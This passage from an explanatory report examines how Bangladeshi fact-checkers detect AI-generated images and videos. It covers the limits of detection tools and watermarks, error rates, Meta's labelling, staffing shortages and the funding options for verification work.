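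This is strong evidence, because anyone can compare the two pictures. But a supposed original may also be fake. When an image showing a member of parliament sitting behind bottles of alcohol spread, other users shared a version without the bottles as the real photograph. Islam explains in *AI-edited image places alcohol in front of BNP member of parliament* that this version had also been edited with AI.

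SynthID is a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. Participating AI tools embed it in files they create or edit, as a signal that people cannot see or hear but matching software can detect. Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* explains that the signal survives changes to a picture's size and quality, which is useful for material that people have copied and forwarded many times. Google's and OpenAI's tools both add it, according to Full Fact's *Video of ‘British Muslims’ marching for ‘halal standards’ is an AI fake*.

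A positive SynthID result is therefore good evidence that AI was involved, but a negative result is little evidence that it wasn't, because the maker may have used a tool that doesn't add the watermark. The watermark also doesn't show whether AI generated the whole scene or retouched a real photograph. When FactWatch checked a picture of a dog on Hadi's grave, it found the unedited photograph through a reverse image search, then used SynthID to confirm that AI had altered the viral version.

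DeepFake-o-meter, an open platform run by the University at Buffalo, can check files that have no watermark. A user uploads a file, and several detection models each estimate how likely it is to be fake. The models detect statistical traces that people cannot see. They tend to do worse on output from generators that were not covered in their training, and on files that have lost fine detail because an app compressed them. The models can also disagree, and the user then has to decide which result to trust.

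### What an error rate means in practice

A detection tool can have high accuracy and still be wrong about many of the clips it flags, because most clips are real. Suppose a fact-checker runs 1,000 clips through a tool, and 100 of them are AI-made. The rates below are hypothetical.

| | Stronger tool | Weaker tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI-made clips it catches | 95% | 70% |
| Share of real clips it wrongly flags | 5% | 15% |
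| AI-made clips flagged, out of 100 | 95 | 70 |
| Real clips flagged, out of 900 | 45 | 135 |
| Chance that a flagged clip is AI-made | 68% | 34% |

Two out of three of the weaker tool's flags are wrong, and it misses 30 fakes. How often a flag is right also depends on how common fakes are. Even the stronger tool's flags would be right only about 16 per cent of the time if 10 of the 1,000 clips were AI-made, compared with 89 per cent if 300 were.

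A second check helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the fact-checker used two weaker tools and accepted a flag only when both agreed. If their errors were independent, this would leave 49 correct flags and about 20 wrong ones, but it would miss half the fakes. Detection models trained on similar data are likely to get the same files wrong, so the real gain would be smaller. A reverse image search fails for different reasons, so it complements a detector better than another detector does.

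This is one way to understand Rahman's remark that people with tools are struggling too, although he did not explain it. Noshin Tabassum of Dismislab found that in March 2026 the newspapers Jugantor and Inqilab illustrated the arrest of Hadi's suspected killers with an AI-generated picture of the two men. It is not clear whether either paper had tried to verify the picture.

### Whether Bengali makes detection harder

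Gamage and colleagues write that automated detection and moderation systems perform substantially worse on Bengali content. They cite research largely on moderation, but recognising hate speech is a different task from recognising a cloned voice. Their own evidence comes from online workshops with 49 people in Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh. An Indian fact-checker described trying to respond to fakes in three languages with tools trained mostly on English. The Bangladeshi workshop had only 12 participants, mainly lawyers, activists and students, and did not measure any tool's error rate.

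The language problem should be worst for audio. A detector trained on English speech may flag unfamiliar Bengali sounds as synthetic, or miss the flaws in a cloned Bengali voice. A photograph has no language unless it contains writing, so the Bengali language itself should not have made the Kayem picture harder for a detector to classify.

A detection model may still do worse than its published accuracy suggests on South Asian faces, or on pictures from cheap phones that several apps have compressed in turn, if it was trained on few of them. SynthID should be less sensitive to these differences because it looks for a signal that the generator put in the image. But until someone tests a tool on Bangladeshi material, a fact-checker in Dhaka cannot know which column of the table better reflects its accuracy on that material.

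### Labels and advice to the public

Platforms could spare users much of this work by labelling AI content themselves. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) shows that Meta was far from doing so. In June 2025 a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI video of destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa, which got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta's systems did not send it to a human moderator. Software put it in the fact-checkers' queue, but no one reviewed it. AFP had already debunked a nearly identical video, but a text overlay may have stopped Meta's software from matching the two.

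Meta has three labels for such material. It can apply the basic "AI Info" label automatically only to still images, by reading metadata that many AI tools leave in the file. Users can easily remove this metadata. For video and audio, Meta relies on users to disclose that they used AI. Its in-house policy teams must decide when to apply the "High Risk" and "High Risk AI" labels, which are meant for content that could seriously deceive the public. These two labels do not reduce a post's reach, unlike a fact-checker's "Altered" rating.

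This explains how the Uttorbongo videos could go unlabeled, since someone who invents a voter to win an election has little reason to disclose it. The board told Meta that it should have applied the High Risk AI label to the Haifa video and should use such labels far more often. It also recommended better detection tools for images, audio and video, a separate set of rules for AI content, and visible information about a file's origin wherever that information exists. Better detectors would still wrongly flag some genuine content, but labeling it would leave it online.

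The EU mission found that Meta entered Bangladesh's campaign without a dedicated election centre and worked with only three fact-checking organisations. On election day, FactWatch and two others published about 70 checks and analyses, which reached about four million Facebook users. That was impressive for small organisations, but the fruit seller alone had drawn twice as many views.

For now, much of the checking is left to the public. On 1 December 2026 the Bangladesh Army's public relations office warned that people were using AI to spread falsehoods about the army. It advised users to look for inconsistencies in the picture and sound of suspicious videos and, if necessary, to use fact-checkers and detection tools, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh Army warns of AI-generated disinformation spreading across social media* (2026). Checking before sharing is sensible, but it takes skills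 that many people lack. The EU mission cites a 2020 study in which 82 per cent of rural Bangladeshis had few or no digital skills.

The army also told people to follow its official pages for reliable information about it. That will help when someone invents a statement by a general, but it is a poor way to tell whether a video of soldiers misbehaving is real, as the Dhaka police showed with the photograph of their own officer.

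## What fact-checkers need to keep up with generative AI

"Educating people to critically evaluate information is just as important as fact-checking itself," Rahman told reporters in January 2025, according to The Daily Ittefaq. On 27 September 2026, at FactFest, a two-day conference for fact-checkers, he said we will get a better society only if children understand the whole ecosystem of information, bdnews24.com reported. In both remarks he was talking about the public, and he gave no figures for the staff, money or tools that fact-checkers need, so evidence on those has to come from other people.

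FactWatch has combined teaching with fact-checking from the start. By the time of its 2022 application to the IFCN, which Fariya assessed, its team had designed a university course on fact-checking in journalism, and the University Grants Commission had approved it. Some student interns stay on after their internships, so teaching also helps FactWatch recruit.

The project also teaches people outside its own classrooms. ULAB's *Navigating Cross-Border Misinformation* (2024) describes day-long workshops that trained more than 100 people in November 2024. ULAB's *FactWatch Engages Local Stakeholders in Kulaura to Strengthen Community Resilience Against Misinformation* (2025) describes a community discussion that FactWatch held in August 2025 in Kulaura, a north-eastern town, with schoolteachers, religious leaders, youth club members and local journalists. The Asia Foundation, an American non-profit,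 supported both. ULAB's accounts cover who came and what they discussed, but not whether anyone got better at judging claims.

Workshops of this size cannot reach a country of over 170 million people, which is a good argument for starting in schools. Tasnim Jara, a politician on the same FactFest panel as Rahman, cited studies in which children with a simple guide could judge whether a claim was reliable. She wants schools to begin these lessons in the lower grades. But a ten-year-old who starts next year will not vote until the mid-2030s, and advice to look for unblinking eyes or garbled lettering will be useless long before then. Lessons on checking who posted something and who else has confirmed it should stay useful for longer.

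Users would still need fact-checkers even if they were better taught. Someone who looks up a suspicious video has to find a reliable answer, preferably in Bengali and on the same day. Teaching people to check may therefore increase demand for fact-checks, at least at first.

### Too few people

Bangladesh has only 40 to 50 institutional fact-checkers, according to the Digitally Right survey that Rahman helped launch in November 2025. That is about one for every 3.4 to 4.3 million people. The survey, which digibanglatech.news covered, also found that most mainstream news outlets have no dedicated verification team, and that journalists and fact-checkers often lack technological skills and ways to coordinate. At the launch, Shawkat Hossain, head of online at Prothom Alo, said that the media's traditional verification methods would no longer work and that journalists need specialised training.

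Rumor Scanner began with six people during the pandemic and had 20 by early 2025, Dhaka Tribune reported. If most of them check claims, it may employ up to half of Bangladesh's fact-checkers.

Workload is a better measure than the ratio to population, because false claims do not increase in proportion to population. Rumor Scanner identified 3,210 false claims in the first half of 2026, or almost 18 a day, according to Parbatta News, about 79 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. Some of the increase may come from Rumor Scanner's growth, and the election clearly contributed, since the count fell by about 37 per cent from the first quarter to the second.

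Senior editors at six organisations interviewed for *Fact-checking Initiatives in Bangladesh, India, and Nepal* (2018) complained of too few resources, too little technology and political pressure before generative AI became widespread. AI makes the shortage of resources worse because one person can now produce a convincing video in minutes, while checking it may still take a trained person hours.

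### Checking the same claim twice

Fact-checkers could check more claims with the same staff by sharing work. In *Political misinformation peaks as false claims of rallies, clashes, and quotes spread*, Das and Raso counted 1,345 fact-checks that eight organisations, including FactWatch, published between July and September 2025. These covered 960 distinct claims, so the other 385 fact-checks, or 29 per cent, duplicated another organisation's work. Those 385 are more than twice the number FactWatch published in an average quarter of 2024.

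Coordination would not free all of that time. Two teams that independently reach the same verdict provide better evidence than one, and each organisation has its own readers. Meta's programme also makes some repetition necessary, because if an organisation outside it debunks a video first, one of Meta's partners still has to rate the post before Facebook will label it.

Much of the remaining repetition probably happens because teams start on the same viral post without knowing about each other. A shared list of claims in progress would help, most of all with video, which made up 66 per cent of the fact-checks in that quarter, up from 48 per cent in the previous one. A team that had traced a clip to its source could share the link, and a second team could confirm it in minutes.

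Sharing could also help fact-checkers measure how often detection tools are wrong on Bangladeshi material, which nobody yet knows. They could pool the AI fakes they have already debunked with a similar number of genuine files, then run each tool on the collection and count its errors. They would need to include only files they had confirmed as fake or genuine by other means, such as finding the original, to avoid checking the tools against the tools' own answers.

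### Less money from Meta

Speakers at FactFest's closing discussion named uncertain funding and distance from the mainstream media as major challenges for fact-checkers in Bangladesh. bdnews24.com reports that they also saw risks in using advertising and partnerships with news outlets to address these problems, because fact-checkers have to avoid any appearance of bias. For example, a fact-checker in business with Jugantor or Inqilab would have had a conflict of interest when the paper used an AI-generated picture of Hadi's suspected killers.

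Shuvashish Das Ray Dip, now FactWatch's assistant editor, told the meeting that the number of fact-checking organisations had recently fallen worldwide but risen in Bangladesh. He was right about the worldwide fall. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active projects on 1 June, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped.

The evidence for the Bangladeshi half is weaker. Dismislab's review of the third quarter of 2025 drew on eight organisations, and Partho Protim Das (2026) used nine for early 2026, but Dismislab chooses which ones to include. More organisations would not necessarily mean more fact-checkers. If the same few dozen people were spread over more teams, they would probably repeat each other's work more often.

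The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) shows that funding for fact-checkers has shrunk. Among 137 organisations, Meta's programme supplied an average of 34.3 per cent of revenue in 2025, down from 45.5 per cent a year earlier. About 38 per cent cut full-time staff, and 76 per cent called their finances vulnerable or in crisis. These figures are worldwide and do not show how FactWatch is doing under its own contract with Meta.

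The survey also suggests that funding is a bigger problem for fact-checkers than access to technology. Asked to name up to three main challenges, 89 per cent of the organisations chose funding, 37 per cent staffing or expertise, and 31 per cent access to technology. Half called AI fakes a major challenge to their work. Money also limits their use of tools, since nearly half named high costs as an obstacle to using AI themselves. For the same question, 36.5 per cent named poor support for languages other than English.

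Dulamkhorloo Baatar's Mongolian Fact-Checking Center got most of its income from Meta, which then scaled back its contract. Her other organisation lost American aid money. *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) reports that after these cuts Baatar turned to government bodies and private companies, including a project with the police on online scams. She called that project quite a success but a huge challenge behind the scenes. FactWatch would find a similar deal harder to defend, because it also checks footage of the police.

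At a forum in Taipei in May 2025, Baatar said that after Zuckerberg called fact-checkers biased, people in Mongolia spread word that her centre was closing, and it lost many of its followers. Bui, in *Foresee a post-Meta era for fact-checkers in Asia*, also quotes Jency Jacob, managing editor of Boom, Meta's first partner in Bangladesh, who expects many small organisations to close if Meta leaves. Boom has deliberately kept its newsroom small, and it runs newsletters and media literacy workshops to depend less on any one funder.

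### Who could pay, and what it would cost in independence

Few of the possible remedies have a published budget, so the entries below are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Cost | Speed | Threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform money | Paid by Meta, and shrinking | Already in place | The company sets the terms and can leave |
| Donor grants | Tens of thousands of dollars per organisation | Months | Work may follow donors' priorities |
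| Public commission | Probably high, paid by taxpayers | Probably years | The government may control appointments and budget |
| Government projects | Undisclosed, paid by taxpayers | Already under way | Officials may judge claims about their own government |
| Shared forum | Low | Weeks or months | The host or largest member may dominate |
| Real-time desk | Moderate, mostly salaries | Weeks, if trained staff are available | Depends on who runs and pays for it |

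Meta's money is still the easiest to defend on principle, because the company profits from the posts that fact-checkers have to correct. It also comes with labels on posts, which no other funder can provide. Qadruddin Shishir, then at AFP, urged the government in January 2025 to press Meta to expand the programme in Bangladesh. The company has little reason to agree while it is testing Community Notes as a replacement. Jacob cited a study which found that most people who write such notes rely on news articles or existing fact-checks. Meta could therefore still benefit from fact-checkers' work if it stopped paying for it.

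Fact-checkers funded by donors are freer to criticise Meta, but donors are few and overstretched. The Asia Foundation supported FactWatch's workshops, its community campaign and the survey that measured the shortage, so a change of plan at one foundation could affect all three. The IFCN's emergency fund gave $30,000 each to 25 of 51 eligible applicants, according to Poynter's *IFCN awards $750,000 to 25 fact-checkers navigating a funding crisis*. None of the 25 is Bangladeshi, though it is not public whether any Bangladeshi organisations applied. Fact-checkers also have to compete for funding with other charities that are short of money, as *2,200 NGOs at risk of funding crunch, shows BIDS study* (2026) indicates.

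Mofizur Rahman, a professor at Dhaka University, has proposed an independent fact-checking commission to avoid corporate and government influence. The Daily Ittefaq wrote that Sumon Rahman "echoed this view", but it quoted him only on media literacy, which does not show that he supports a commission. The proposal does not say who would appoint and pay the members, which is the hardest part. If the government did both, a commission could give official verdicts on the government's critics. A fixed budget and appointments by several bodies would reduce that danger, but they would take time to negotiate.

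Information minister Zahir Uddin Swapon told parliament on 8 July 2026 that the government had launched two projects against the misuse of AI and deepfakes because its existing staff could not cope. BSS's *Govt's launches two projects to tackle AI, deepfake threats* (2026) does not give the projects' names, budgets or methods. Swapon also mentioned agreements to learn from China's experience with AI, which raises concerns about independence, given China's record of censorship. In June he had said that a government committee on rumours and fact-checking was working around the clock, according to Ekushey TV.

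The state already publishes fact-checks through BanglaFact, a team at the Press Institute Bangladesh, the government body that trains journalists. In September, BanglaFact rejected a claim by Mahila Parishad, a women's rights organisation, that 31,000 children were missing (BSS, *BanglaFact identifies Mahila Parishad’s 31,000 missing children claim as false*, 2026). BanglaFact may well be right, but a high number of missing children would embarrass any government, so readers have reason to want the same check from a fact-checker the government does not pay.

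A shared forum is the cheapest option. Digitally Right recommended a non-partisan one for fact-checkers and journalists. The Mass Media Reforms Commission, whose proposals Reform Tracker (2025) lists, suggested that news organisations jointly fund an independent verification service because few can afford their own. Dhaka Tribune (2026) reports that UNESCO and Digitally Right held a workshop in January 2026 that brought together fact-checking bodies, more than 20 civil society groups, and representatives of Meta and TikTok. The workshop suggests that the people involved are willing to meet, though it falls well short of a working forum. A forum would not pay anyone's salary, so fact-checkers would still need new funding.

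Susan Vize, UNESCO's representative in Bangladesh, wants fact-checking to work in real time and be available to journalists, according to The Daily Star's *Improved, real-time fact-checking must to curb misinfo*. Bangladesh tried something close to this for the February election, when the UN and MRDI, a Bangladeshi media organisation, set up a hotline and verification desk that news outlets could contact at any hour, according to UNDP's *UN Support to the 13th National Parliamentary Elections of Bangladesh* (2026). UNDP does not report how many outlets used it or how quickly they got answers.

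Such a desk can stop a newspaper from printing a fake, which is better than correcting it afterwards. It also has to be able to say "we don't know yet", because a fact-checker under pressure to answer within minutes could repeat the Dhaka police's mistake and call a genuine photograph AI-made.

Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five full-time staff, once holidays and sick leave are included. A single shared desk would therefore need at least a tenth of the country's institutional fact-checkers. If each of the eight organisations in Das and Raso's count ran its own desk, they would need about 40 people, nearly all of the country's institutional fact-checkers.
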